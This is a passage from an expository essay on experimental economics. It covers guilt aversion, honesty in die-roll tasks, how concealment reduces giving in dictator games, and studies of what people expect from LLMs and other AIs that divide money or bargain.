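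To detect both types, Khalmetski and colleagues had 191 dictators in Frankfurt divide 14 euros. Each dictator stated a gift for each of 19 levels of the recipient's guess, and the recipient's real guess determined which gift counted. Across pairs, the correlation between guesses and gifts was again close to zero (−0.017). But 54% of the dictators varied their gifts systematically with the guess, compared with about 4% in simulations with random gifts. Of all the dictators, 38% gave more when the recipient expected more, and 16% gave less.

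These reactions don't cancel out completely. For each extra euro of expectation, the first group raised their gifts by 58 cents on average and the second group cut theirs by 53 cents. If we treat everyone else as not reacting, the average gift rises by

(0.38 × 58) − (0.16 × 53) ≈ 14 cents.

An effect this small is easy to miss when some dictators give much more than others. So both teams could be right if many people react to expectations but the average gift hardly changes.

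Filling in 19 gifts side by side may also have encouraged dictators to vary them, even if they would have ignored a single guess. Khalmetski and colleagues got similar results from another 88 dictators, whose recipients had agreed to pass on their guesses, but these dictators filled in the same kind of list.

The Frankfurt data also support Ellingsen and colleagues' suspicion about false consensus. Khalmetski and colleagues asked dictators to estimate what recipients had guessed, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the dictators' gifts. The recipients' actual guesses had almost no relation to what they received. An experimenter who had asked only for the dictators' estimates would therefore have found strong support for guilt aversion.

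Guilt also seems to depend on whether the expectation is reasonable. In *The limits of guilt*, gifts rose with the recipient's expectation up to about half of the money, then fell as she expected more. Dictators with 16 euros gave an average of 2.57 euros when the recipient expected nothing, 3.75 when she expected 8 and 2.88 when she expected everything. They may have thought that a recipient who expected more than half had only herself to blame for her disappointment. If so, people take an empirical expectation seriously only if it doesn't exceed what the norm allows.

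### Why people don't report a six every time

Some people may behave well because they want to be honest, or to think of themselves as honest. Researchers usually study this by having people roll a die in private and paying them based on the number they report. *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) introduced this method.

*Preferences for truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies in which more than 44,000 people in 47 countries reported the results of private die rolls, coin flips and similar tasks. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

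Suppose people roll a die and are paid the number they report, in euros. Honest people earn 3.50 on average and people who always report a six earn 6, so the possible gain is 2.50. If people give up three-quarters of that gain, the average report is about 4.13. We can't tell from that average whether a quarter of people always report a six and everyone else is honest, or whether many people exaggerate a little.

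Small stakes don't seem to be the reason for this honesty, because Abeler and colleagues found much the same result when the payoffs were up to 500 times as large. They identify two main motives, a preference for being honest and a preference for being seen as honest. A simple way to write them together is

*u* = *r* − *L* − *s*Λ(*r*),

where *r* is the number reported and paid, *L* is the cost of telling a lie (zero if the report is true), Λ(*r*) is the share of people reporting that number who are lying, and *s* is how much the person minds looking like a liar.

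If *L* were the only cost, everyone who lied would report a six, since a lie that pays 5 costs as much as one that pays 6. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found that many people lie but stop short of the best-paying number. The last term can explain this. Suppose half of all reported sixes are lies, one in five reported fives is a lie, and nobody lies about a one. Someone rolls a one and has *L* = 1 and *s* = 4:

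- Reporting a six is worth 6 − 1 − (4 × 0.5) = 3.
- Reporting a five is worth 5 − 1 − (4 × 0.2) = 3.2.
- Telling the truth is worth 1.

This person reports a five because a six looks more suspicious. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2016), an earlier version of the paper by Abeler and colleagues, concluded that only the two motives together could explain the evidence.

People can also care about how they appear to themselves. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed in *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008) that people cheat as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. In a simple version, a lie of size *d* does no harm to a person's self-image up to some limit and a great deal of harm beyond it, so people overstate their results only a little. This also explains why someone who rolls a one might not report a six. Similarly, the people who returned full wallets in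 Cohn and colleagues' experiment may have done so because keeping the money would have made them feel like thieves.

Mazar and colleagues expected people to cheat less when something reminded them of their moral standards. They tested this with a task in which people search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to ten, then report how many grids they solved. Among students who could cheat, those who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed 1.45 fewer solved grids than those who had recalled ten books.

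This result did not replicate. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment. In its main analysis of 4,674 people across 19 laboratories, those who recalled the commandments claimed on average 0.11 *more* grids than the comparison group (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.31).

The failure concerns the effect of a moral reminder, and people might still protect their self-image without one. But that effect was one of the theory's more distinctive predictions. People do cheat less than they could, which fits the theory, but a dislike of lying or of looking dishonest would explain it just as well.

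Die-roll experiments also test honesty, which is narrower than fairness. Participants must make a report that is either true or false, whereas a dictator can keep all the money without lying. The money in a die-roll experiment comes from the researcher, so no other participant is waiting for a share.

### When the counterpart doesn't know how much there is

The motives come apart when the counterpart can't see that a division is unfair. Suppose a dictator has 50 euros to divide. In one case, the recipient knows this and expects 25. In the other, she thinks that there are only 10 euros and expects 5. With the same values of γ and θ as before, the gifts are:

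| Dictator's only motive | Recipient knows there are 50 euros | Recipient believes there are 10 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Following the norm of an equal split (γ = 0.25) | 23 | 23 |
| Avoiding guilt (θ = 1.2) | 25 | 5 |
| Not lying, when nobody asks about the sum | 0 | 0 |

The norm follower compares the gift with half of the real sum, so the recipient's ignorance doesn't affect how much he gives. The guilt-averse dictator is the most generous of the three when the recipient is well informed, but keeps 45 euros without feeling guilty when she isn't. A surprise seeker might be more generous to the uninformed recipient, because anything above 5 euros would pleasantly surprise her.

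Norm-following may be less reliable than it looks in the table. The formula treats *c*\* as fixed, but in Bicchieri's account people follow a norm only if they believe that enough others follow it and expect them to do so too. A dictator can believe this about people in general even if the recipient doesn't know there is more to share. But a dictator who thinks the norm creates an obligation only to people waiting for their share might feel no obligation to this recipient.

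Even if a recipient's expectation stays the same, the gift can depend on whether she knows that the dictator will see her guess. Khalmetski and colleagues gave 127 dictators 10 euros each and showed them how much their recipient expected to get. After guessing, some recipients were told that the dictator would see their guess before choosing, and others weren't. The dictators knew whether their recipient had been told. They gave 1.68 euros on average to recipients who had been told and 1.01 euros to those who hadn't.

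A dictator who cared only about the recipient's disappointment would treat informed and uninformed recipients alike. The difference in treatment suggests that dictators also care about blame. An uninformed recipient who gets less than she hoped for may think the dictator misjudged her expectations, while an informed one knows the dictator let her down on purpose. Some dictators will pay to leave the game quietly before the recipient hears of it, and they may also be doing this to avoid blame or to avoid disappointing her.

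The wish to be seen as honest similarly depends on someone having grounds for suspicion. In the die-roll example, a six looks suspicious because everyone knows how often a fair die lands on six. A recipient who believes there are 10 euros and gets 5 has no reason for suspicion.

A dislike of lying doesn't depend on what the recipient expects or suspects, but it affects what the dictator does only when he has to say something. If the recipient asks how much money there is, a dictator who hates lying can no longer hide the sum by staying silent. He may admit to having 50 euros and still keep them all. But once the recipient knows the sum, she may expect more, which gives a guilt-averse dictator a reason to share.

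## How fairness falls when unfairness can be hidden

In an ordinary dictator game, the recipient doesn't know who the dictator is, but the experimenter does, and the recipient knows that somebody had money to share. Researchers have tried hiding the dictator's choice from the experimenter, hiding the whole game from the recipient, and preventing the recipient from knowing whether a division was fair. These changes usually reduce gifts, but by very different amounts, and in most experiments some people still give.

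### When the experimenter can't see who gave

Students may share because of the experimenter. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, suggest that they may not want to look greedy, or may fear that a selfish choice will affect which later experiments they can join. To remove these worries, the researchers designed a double-blind dictator game, which reached a journal in 1994:

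1. Fourteen dictators sit in one room and fourteen recipients in another. A fifteenth student in the dictators' room acts as monitor and hands out plain envelopes.
2. Twelve of the envelopes hold ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper. The other two hold twenty blank slips.
3. Each dictator opens the envelope inside a large cardboard box at the back of the room, takes out any ten pieces of paper and leaves ten, so all the returned envelopes feel equally thick.
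4. The monitor carries the envelopes to the other room. Each recipient picks one, and the monitor records its contents without names.

Even a recipient who finds ten blank slips can't be certain that anyone was selfish, because her envelope may never have held money. But this leaves only a little doubt. Over three sessions, dictators took all the money from 23 envelopes and another six never held any, so someone who knew these results and found only blank slips could be 79% sure that a dictator had kept everything.

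Those 23 were 64% of the 36 dictators who had money to divide. Only two of the 36 split it equally, and one gave away $9. *Giving in Dictator Games* (Koch and Normann, 2005) puts the average gift at 9.2% of the sum. Hoffman and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, in which 70% of dictators gave something and the average gift was 24%.

Different teams ran these two experiments, so secrecy may not explain the whole difference. Hoffman and colleagues also found that gifts were nearly as low when the experimenter could see dictators' choices, but dictators had earned their role in a quiz and the instructions described the division as a sale. Koch and Normann note that Bolton and colleagues (1998) found no significant effect of hiding choices from the experimenter. But Koch and Normann did replicate the low giving when they followed the double-blind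 procedure at Royal Holloway College in England, where 58% of dictators kept everything and the average gift was 10.3%.

In *Anonymity in the dictator game revisited*, Franzen and Pointner (2012) wondered whether dictators fully trust even these precautions. They used the randomised response technique, which mixes people's choices with chance so that nobody can interpret any one person's answer. Suppose a private coin toss tells half of the dictators to keep everything and leaves the other half free to choose. The experimenter can't tell whether someone who returned an empty envelope chose to keep the money or was told to. But if 18% of envelopes contain money, the experimenter can work out that about 36% of those free to choose gave something.

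In two experiments with a total of 290 people, the technique reduced gifts from their level in an ordinary double-blind game to negligible amounts. Franzen and Pointner suspect that dictators give in order to look fair to recipients and experimenters. They may be right, but dictators may also use the random device as an excuse, finding it easier to be selfish when they know that chance forces some people to be, even if they already believed that nobody was watching.

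Anonymity could make selfishness seem more acceptable, or it could make people care less about what is acceptable. *Why Does Anonymity Make Us Misbehave* (Krysowski and Tremewan, 2020) found that changes in the norm couldn't fully explain anonymity's effect on behaviour, because anonymity also changed how much people would pay to follow the norm. In Krupka and Weber's formula, this means anonymity affects γ, the weight a person puts on the norm. People who keep more for themselves when anonymous may therefore still know what others think they ought to do.

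### Pictures of watching eyes

Error management theory suggests that dictators give because part of their mind never quite believes they are alone. If so, a picture of eyes might make them more generous, as it did in a 2005 experiment by Haley and Fessler. Nettle and colleagues (2013) repeated the test with 118 people and found that eyes made them more likely to give something but didn't raise the average gift.

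In *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, Northover, Pedersen and colleagues carried out two larger meta-analyses and found no evidence in either that these cues make people more generous. According to the British Psychological Society, one combined 26 experiments with 2,700 people and looked at average gifts, and the other combined 27 experiments with nearly 20,000 people and looked at whether they gave anything.

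*Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* (Nettle, 2022) accepts that the effect is more fragile in economic games than it first seemed, but objects that the meta-analysis covered only studies done under certain conditions. *Is the watching-eye effect a fluke?* argues that the effect may depend on how many people are nearby. Watching eyes may also deter bad behaviour more than they encourage giving. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?*, a meta-analysis of 15 experiments with 2,035 people, found that watching eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35%.

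So pictures of eyes provide little support for the idea that dictators give because they can't help feeling watched. But they are a weak test of that idea, since everyone can see that a picture isn't a person.

### Paying a dollar to leave quietly

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, hid the game from the recipient rather than from the experimenter. Students at Carnegie Mellon University divided $10 in a dictator game while the recipients, in the same room, thought they were there only for an unrelated task. After each dictator chose a division, but before the recipient heard anything, the experimenter unexpectedly offered the dictator $9 to leave. If the dictator accepted, the recipient would get nothing and never learn about the game.

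In the first experiment, 11 of 40 dictators (28%) accepted the offer, as did 9 of 21 (43%) in the second, even though it looks like a bad one. A dictator who cares only about money does better by keeping all $10, and one who cares about the recipient could give her $1 and still have $9. Of the 43 dictators across both experiments who had originally decided to give something, 17 left instead.

Dana, Cain and Dawes compare this to crossing the street to avoid a beggar. They also cite a 1973 experiment in which a caller who sounded African American rang white Americans, apparently by mistake, and needed them to call a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help if they heard his request, but also more likely to hang up before he could make it.

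The dictators might instead have left because they wanted to escape responsibility, preferred not to have a choice, or assumed that the experimenter wanted them to accept. To check, Dana, Cain and Dawes gave another 24 dictators a private game in which the recipient would never learn of the division, whether or not the dictator left. Any gift reached her as an unexplained addition to her pay for the other task. The three alternative explanations would apply equally to this game, but only one dictator (4%) paid to leave, so the dictators in the earlier game apparently left because of what the recipient would know.

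Guilt about disappointing the recipient explains only some of this. Suppose a dictator thinks the recipient expects $5, and feels 50 cents' worth of guilt for each dollar she falls short. Keeping everything is worth $10 − (0.5 × $5) = $7.50 to her, so leaving with $9 is better. A dictator with stronger guilt, who would give $5 and keep $5, gains even more by leaving. If guilt were the only motive, everyone who planned to give more than $1 should have left. But 26 of the 43 givers stayed and gave money. They may have cared about the recipient, or felt bound by a choice they had already made.

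### Private gifts

In the private game, the recipient never knows that anyone had a choice. Dictators in this game gave $1.79 on average, compared with $2.67 in the ordinary game, and a quarter still gave half. With so few people, the difference in averages could easily be chance (*p* = 0.18).

Winking (2014), in *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game*, ran a larger version online, where 383 people divided $1 in steps of 5 cents. He varied when the recipient would hear about the game:

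| When the recipient learns of the game | Average gift | Gave nothing | Gave 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 19.3 cents | 49% | 5% |
| Never | 13.5 cents | 57% | 5% |
| Only if she gets nothing | 19.3 cents | 34% | 16% |
| Only if she gets something | 18.3 cents | 57% | 1% |

When recipients would learn about the game only if they were given nothing, more people gave the minimum of 5 cents. In effect, they were paying to keep the recipient from finding out, and this time nobody had suggested it to them. This supports the finding that people will pay to hide selfishness.

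The last row is harder to reconcile with it. These dictators could keep the whole dollar without the recipient ever knowing, which is a better deal than leaving with nine-tenths of it. Yet the share who gave nothing was only eight percentage points higher than in the ordinary game, which was not a statistically significant difference. Perhaps people need someone to point out that they can secretly keep the money, or perhaps the study was too small to detect an effect. With about 95 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from roughly −6 to 22 points.

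Koch and Normann hid choices from both the experimenter and the recipient. They picked recipients at random from British phone books and mailed them whatever the dictators gave. Some recipients also got the instructions, so they knew what the dictator could have done. Others got coins in an envelope with no explanation. Dictators gave 10.3% of their £10 when recipients got the instructions and 9.4% when they didn't. The share of dictators who kept everything was 58% with the instructions and 64% without.

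Koch and Normann conclude that dictators with complete anonymity don't care whether the recipient knows how they treated her. The result fits that view, but with only 36 dictators in each group, the study could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in how many gave something. People who give only to look fair may also have already stopped giving because the experimenter couldn't see them, in which case the recipient's knowledge would make little difference to those who still gave.

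### Casino chips at a bus stop

All of these dictators knew they were in an experiment. The blog post *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* points out that a person who comes to a laboratory, reads instructions about dividing money and then gives nothing has done almost nothing there. Some may give simply because giving seems to be the purpose of the session.

Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer (2013) tested this at bus stops in Las Vegas. A man waiting for a bus moved away to take a phone call and turned his back. A second man hurried past, told the person still at the stop that he was late for the airport, and gave them $20 in casino chips he no longer needed. In one version, he added that the person could split the chips with the man on the phone however they liked. The man on the phone then wandered back. The researchers waited 30 seconds before revealing that both men worked for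 them, according to *Winking and Mizer (2013) on a Field Experiment with the Dictator Game* (2016), a summary of the study.

None of the 60 people in these two versions shared any chips. When the researchers openly invited people at the same bus stops to take part in an experiment with chips, most shared some, much as students do in a laboratory. Winking and Mizer conclude in their abstract, reproduced by Decision Science News, that experiments may greatly exaggerate how prosocially people normally behave.

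The open version is a good comparison because it used similar people and the same chips, but the two versions differed in more than secrecy. To share at the bus stop, people had half a minute to start a conversation with a stranger and explain where the chips came from. They may also have thought that no norm applied, since people don't normally offer half the money in their pockets to whoever is standing nearby, and few strangers would expect it. The bus stop may therefore have removed the normative expectation as well as the observer.

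Winking himself wrote a year later that field studies had given mixed results. The lost wallets in Cohn and colleagues' experiment had an owner, and employees reported more than half of those with money in them. *Giving in Dictator Games* (2012), a discussion paper, also presents evidence that dictators give to make up for the recipient's vulnerable position, not merely to do what the experimenter seems to want.

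### Choosing not to know

People can also hide the unfairness of an act from themselves. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, introduced an experiment in which dictators choose between two options, A and B. They see their own payoffs, but not the recipient's. Two cases are equally likely (the dictator's payoff comes first):

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | $6, $1 | $5, $5 |
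| Interests agree | $6, $5 | $5, $1 |

The dictator can click a button for free to see which case applies, and the recipient never learns whether the dictator looked. A recipient who gets $1 therefore can't tell whether the dictator meant to treat her badly.

A dictator who doesn't look has no reason to choose B. Either option gives the recipient an equal chance of $1 or $5, and A pays the dictator $1 more. But anyone who would give up $1 so that the recipient gets $4 more should always look, because that is the only way to know whether the sacrifice would help. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% of the dictators didn't look. They were also significantly less generous than dictators who saw all the payoffs from the start. Dana, Weber and Kuang call the opportunity to be selfish without clearly appearing selfish "moral wiggle room".

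This result has replicated well. Larson and Capra repeated the experiment with pen and paper under double-blind conditions, and made people actively choose whether to look. Many still chose ignorance, so people don't do this only to look good to the experimenter. Grossman and Hua obtained ignorance rates for 14 of the articles in Vu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 22 studies on how chosen ignorance reduces altruism. In those articles, 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) hadn't looked, and the rate was above a third in 11 of the 14.

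The share of people who stayed ignorant also ranged from 16% to 73%, and seemingly trivial details can matter a great deal. In a 2025 experiment by Grossman, Hua and colleagues, about 70% stayed ignorant when one screen showed both the button and the two options, but about 30% did when they had to decide whether to look before moving on to a second screen. Some of the 70% may have overlooked the button or not thought it through, and Grossman and Hua accept that inattention could explain a sizable share of ignorance. But inattention can't explain why people look more readily when the information won't create an obligation.

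People's beliefs about what others do also affect whether they look. Hua (2025), in *I Didn't Know Either*, told dictators that 10%, 30% or 70% of people in a similar study had stayed ignorant. Dictators were more likely to look when they heard that most others had looked, especially if they had expected ignorance to be common. This effect of an empirical expectation suggests that people would look less if they knew how often others don't. Hua also found signs that just asking people to predict what others do makes them more likely to look, although this comes from a comparison with earlier experiments.

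### Offering half of a smaller sum

In an ultimatum game, a proposer who alone knows the size of the sum can make a greedy offer look fair. *Moral hypocrisy in economic games* (Caviola and Faulmüller, 2014) describes an experiment by Overgaauw and colleagues (2012) in which the proposer might see ten coins and know that the responder saw only eight. The more coins were hidden, the less proposers offered, including those who were only eight years old.

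When the responder can't see the total, a proposer who offers four of ten coins appears to be offering half of eight. Güth, Huck and Ockenfels (1996) ran a game with hidden sums and concluded that "you feel better when others do not know how greedy you are" (quoted in the published version of Koch and Normann's paper).

However, a lower offer in these games doesn't necessarily mean that the proposer has become less fair. Suppose a responder rejects anything below 30% of what she thinks the sum is. A completely selfish proposer with 50 euros has to offer 15 if she knows the sum, but only 3 if she thinks it is 10. His offer falls by 80% although he never cared about fairness. If he offers 5, half of the smaller sum, he gives her 2 euros more than he needs to. He might do this to feel less greedy, or just because he is unsure what she will accept.

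In the private dictator games, the recipient can't reject anything, so the dictator has no reason to guard against rejection. Gifts still fell by about a third when the recipient didn't know there was a sum to divide. This drop is probably a better guide than ultimatum offers to how much fairness depends on what the other person knows.

### Being fair or looking fair

Caviola and Faulmüller argue, based on experiments like these, that people mainly pursue their own interests as long as they can appear fair to others and to themselves. The psychologist Daniel Batson calls this moral hypocrisy.

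This describes many people well. Someone who plans to give $5 and then pays $1 to make sure the recipient never finds out can't have cared much about her getting the $5. Someone who doesn't check whether they are about to hurt another person, even though checking is free, also seems to have little concern for that person.

But the wish to look fair to others can't explain every gift. In the three double-blind groups run by Hoffman and colleagues and by Koch and Normann, 41 of 108 dictators (38%) gave something although nobody could trace the gift to them. Thirteen of the 41 gave to people who received coins in the post without explanation. Those dictators couldn't have hoped to impress the recipient, who didn't know that anyone had made a choice, or the experimenter, who didn't know which choice was whose.

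Koch and Normann accept that people may have given to look good to themselves, or out of guilt, pleasure in giving or concern for the recipient. The motive matters because someone who gives to protect their self-image may stop if they can avoid noticing that they are being selfish. Many people did this when they could choose not to look at the recipient's payoff, which someone who cared about the recipient would have checked.

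The sceptics have a stronger case if being fair means giving about half rather than just giving something. Only two of Hoffman and colleagues' 36 dictators split the money equally, and seven of Koch and Normann's 72 gave 40% or 50%. Equal sharing was more common, at 25%, in the private game, where the recipient was uninformed but the experimenter could still see what the dictator gave.

No experiment here puts the same people through every kind of concealment, so we can't say how many would stay fair throughout. Taken at face value, the bus stop and randomised response results suggest that almost nobody would, but that is probably too pessimistic, because the bus stop changed much more than who was watching and random devices may give people an excuse. A reasonable estimate is that somewhat more than a third of people give at least a little when nobody can trace the choice to them, but less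 than a tenth give close to half.

Selfish dictators aren't necessarily hypocrites, either. Some of Dana, Cain and Dawes's participants said in interviews that they ought to keep all $10 and that others expected them to, so they had no fairness norm to evade.

### Which kind of concealment matters most

The dictator games in the laboratory and online allow a rough comparison of average gifts, as a share of the sum:

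| What the researchers hid | Average gift without this concealment | Average gift with it |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator's choice, from the experimenter (Hoffman and colleagues) | 24% | 9% |
| The game, from the recipient, if the dictator pays $1 (Dana, Cain and Dawes) | 25% | 15% |
| The game, from the recipient, always (Dana, Cain and Dawes) | 27% | 18% |
| The same, online (Winking) | 19% | 14% |
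| The same, when the experimenter can't see who gave (Koch and Normann) | 10% | 9% |

Hiding choices from the experimenter seems to reduce gifts the most, by over 60%, although this is the only row that compares experiments by different teams. Hiding the game from the recipient reduces gifts by roughly 30–40% when the experimenter can still see the choices, and by very little when the experimenter can't. At the bus stop, where people didn't know there was an experimenter, gifts fell to zero. The chosen-ignorance experiments measure something else, but 45% of people in them didn't look, which suggests that many people will also use concealment when it only protects them from knowing what they did.

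Recipients don't seem to expect this much unfairness. In Valencia, La Paz and Granada, they expected roughly 3 to 4 out of 10 on average, and few expected nothing. In the double-blind games, about six in ten dictators gave nothing, and the average gift was 1 out of 10 or less. Nobody asked the recipients in those games for predictions, and they might have guessed lower if they had understood how well the envelopes protected the dictator. But recipients in La Paz and Granada lowered their guesses only a little in circumstances that reduced gifts. People also seem to underestimate how often dictators choose ignorance. In Hua's pilot study, they typically guessed that around 20% of dictators hadn't looked.

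Experience may not correct these expectations, because people don't learn about unfairness that is hidden from them. In the two quiet-exit experiments, 41 recipients learned that there had been a game, and 26 of them (63%) got something. Another 20 recipients got nothing and never learned about the game. Counting everyone, only 43% of dictators gave anything. A recipient who relied on what other recipients reported would therefore overestimate how many dictators gave.

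Hiding the sum can mislead people even more. If a responder gets 5 euros out of what she believes is 10, the proposer seems to have shared equally, and she has reason to expect the same from the next person. But if the sum was really 50 euros, the proposer kept 90% of it and still made her more confident that strangers are fair.

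## What people expect of an AI that divides money or bargains

A stranger who divides money with you or makes you an offer may have left the decision to an AI. You may predict that the AI will do one thing but think it ought to do another, just as you might with a human stranger. Researchers have measured what people think an AI ought to do in the dictator and ultimatum games, but most of the evidence on what people predict comes from other games, in which players choose whether to cooperate.

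### Ratings of a language model's decisions

In September 2025, Niszczota and Antoniou had 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rate every way of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Half rated the divisions as a person's own decisions, and the rest rated them as decisions the person had delegated to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers used Krupka and Weber's matching method, so the ratings measure normative expectations.

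A month later, another 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. Some judged a game in which an LLM made the offer for a person, others one in which an LLM responded for a person, and the rest a game between two people. Both samples were representative of their countries, and Niszczota and Antoniou preregistered both experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

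On Krupka and Weber's scale, neighbouring answers are 0.67 apart. The table shows how the average rating changed when an LLM took the dictator's or the proposer's place:

| Share for the other person, out of 10 | Change in the rating of the division (dictator game) | Change in the rating of rejecting the offer (ultimatum game) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.07 |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.04 |
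| 3 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −0.21 | 0.08 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 7 | −0.10 | 0.12 |
| 8 | −0.06 | 0.15 |
| 9 | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

(For a gift of nothing, the paper's list of differences has −0.010, but this looks like a misprint, since the confidence interval and a separate regression both point to −0.10.)

In the dictator game, raters judged an equal split the most appropriate choice whether a person or an LLM made it. But they judged the LLM's division less appropriate than a person's for every gift from £0 to £7. All eight differences were statistically significant but small. The largest, for a gift of £4, is equivalent to about three in ten raters moving down by one answer.

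Niszczota and Antoniou also report Cliff's delta, which was −0.163 for gifts below half. This means that if we pick one rating of the LLM and one of the person at random, the rating of the LLM is lower 16 percentage points more often than it is higher. For gifts above half, delta was −0.047. Statisticians often call values closer to zero than about 0.15 negligible.

The ratings look more like mild disapproval of letting a machine decide than a demand for a bigger share. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people expect more equitable offers from a machine, because raters approved less of an LLM than of a person giving the same amount, and this drop was larger for low gifts than for high ones. The equal split makes their conclusion doubtful, since its drop was about as large as for a gift of £4 and twice as large as for a gift of nothing. An LLM that raises its gift from £4 to £5 therefore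 gains about as much approval as a person would, and one that goes from nothing to half gains slightly less. The drop for a gift of nothing may be small partly because a rater who already gives a selfish person the lowest rating can't go any lower for a machine.

Raters may have disapproved of delegating the decision, not of using a machine to make it. In the comparison group, the person made the decision themselves, while in the other group they handed it to a machine. Raters might think just as badly of someone who asked a friend to divide the money, and a third group could have tested this.

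### Turning down a machine's offer

Niszczota and Antoniou write in their abstract that people consider it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than from a person. This is true on average across all offers, but the difference comes from offers of more than half. Cliff's delta was 0.109 for those offers, which is again small, and −0.012 for offers below half, where none of the differences was significant. People therefore don't seem to think that a stingy offer from a machine deserves rejection more than one from a person.

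Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people object to a machine that gives away too much of its principal's money. But rejecting an offer of 8 out of 10 leaves the principal with nothing instead of 2. Raters may have suspected that such a generous offer was a mistake, but nobody asked them whether they did.

When the LLM was the responder, people rated its rejections about as acceptable as a person's. The researchers take this to mean that people don't mind machines enforcing fairness. People may still object slightly, since they rated the machine's rejection of an offer of nothing 0.11 lower than a person's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to −0.01 before correction for testing eleven offers.

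These ratings come from onlookers with no money at stake. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied how people respond when they receive the offer themselves. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played five games online, and an early version of ChatGPT made some of the decisions on behalf of a real participant, who kept the resulting money. Responders in the ultimatum game stated the lowest offer they would accept out of 10. On average, they demanded 4.12 from a person and 4.17 from ChatGPT. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.027) but small, equivalent to one person in twenty demanding one unit more.

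Other experiments disagree about whether people respond worse to low offers from humans or from machines. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2003 experiment by Sanfey and colleagues in which people reacted worse to low offers from humans than from computers, perhaps because a computer can't mean to insult anyone. In a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues, people rejected low offers more often when they came from an AI, and high offers less often. This is nearly the opposite of what the norm ratings suggest. But Borthakur's participants played repeatedly, and people may reject an offer without believing that others would approve.

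### Predictions about AI opponents

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) uses a guessing contest. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3, shared if there is a tie. A player who expects the others to choose around 50 should choose a lower number, and one who expects the others to reason the same way should go lower still. Repeating this reasoning leads to zero.

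The 72 students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, a similar model made by Anthropic. Eleven chose zero against the models, compared with three against students. When Barak and Costa-Gomes asked why, six of the eleven wrote that the models could reason their way to zero. Another four thought the models would cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone could share the prize.

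The evidence for the "cooperation" in the paper's title therefore comes from only four people. The evidence that people expect the models to be rational is better but also limited, because everyone played against humans first and may have improved with practice. In one of the four sessions, the human version of this contest was the students' first task. Without that session, the difference in averages shrinks from 6 points to 4 and could be due to chance, although students still chose zero more often against the models.

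The students also overestimated the models, which both chose 50. Those who chose zero still won, because the target was then about 22, so they had little reason to notice the mistake. An opponent who reasons well isn't necessarily fair. Someone who expects an AI to be rational and selfish would expect a low offer from it in an ultimatum game.

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) examined more directly whether people expect an AI to cooperate. In experiments run before ChatGPT existed, about 1,000 Americans played one of four one-shot games with either an anonymous person or an AI that cooperated as often as people had.

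In one of the four games, a trust game, the investor could stop, leaving both players with 30 points, or let the trustee choose between 70 points each and 100 for the trustee alone. Among trustees, 79% expected a human investor to trust them and 83% expected an AI to. Among investors, 56% expected a human trustee to share and 55% expected an AI to. Predictions about humans and AIs were also similar in the other three games.

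The researchers had told players that the AI was being developed to reason similarly to humans, which comes close to telling them what to predict. But in later replications, half the players heard nothing about how the AI reasoned, and those players didn't expect less cooperation from it either. Players were paid for the outcome of the game, not for accurate predictions, so their guesses may have been careless.

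Dvorak and colleagues found less trust in their version of the trust game, where 74% of investors sent money to a human trustee and 62% sent it when ChatGPT decided for the trustee. An investor who cares only about money should send it only if they expect to get enough back, so the gap suggests that investors expected ChatGPT to return less. Participants also rated AI slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, at 2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their caution was reasonable in the trust game, where ChatGPT tended to return little, but not in the games where it always cooperated.

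Chance is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. In the American experiment, 78% of investors trusted the AI and 74% trusted the human. With about 100 people in each group, a true fall of 12 points would rarely produce that result. Differences in how the studies presented the AI may explain more. Dvorak and colleagues named ChatGPT, showed examples of its answers and had each person decide about a human and an AI side by side, which invites people to treat them differently. Karpus and colleagues described an unnamed, humanlike AI to people who played only against it.

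### Exploiting a cooperative AI

The Americans expected the same cooperation from an AI as from a person, but they were less likely to return it to an AI. Once the investor had trusted them, 75% of trustees shared with a human and 34% with an AI. These trustees already knew what the investor had done, so pessimism about what the investor would do can't explain their choice.

The gap was smaller in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate. Each gets 70 points if both cooperate and 30 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 100. In this game, 49% of participants cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI.

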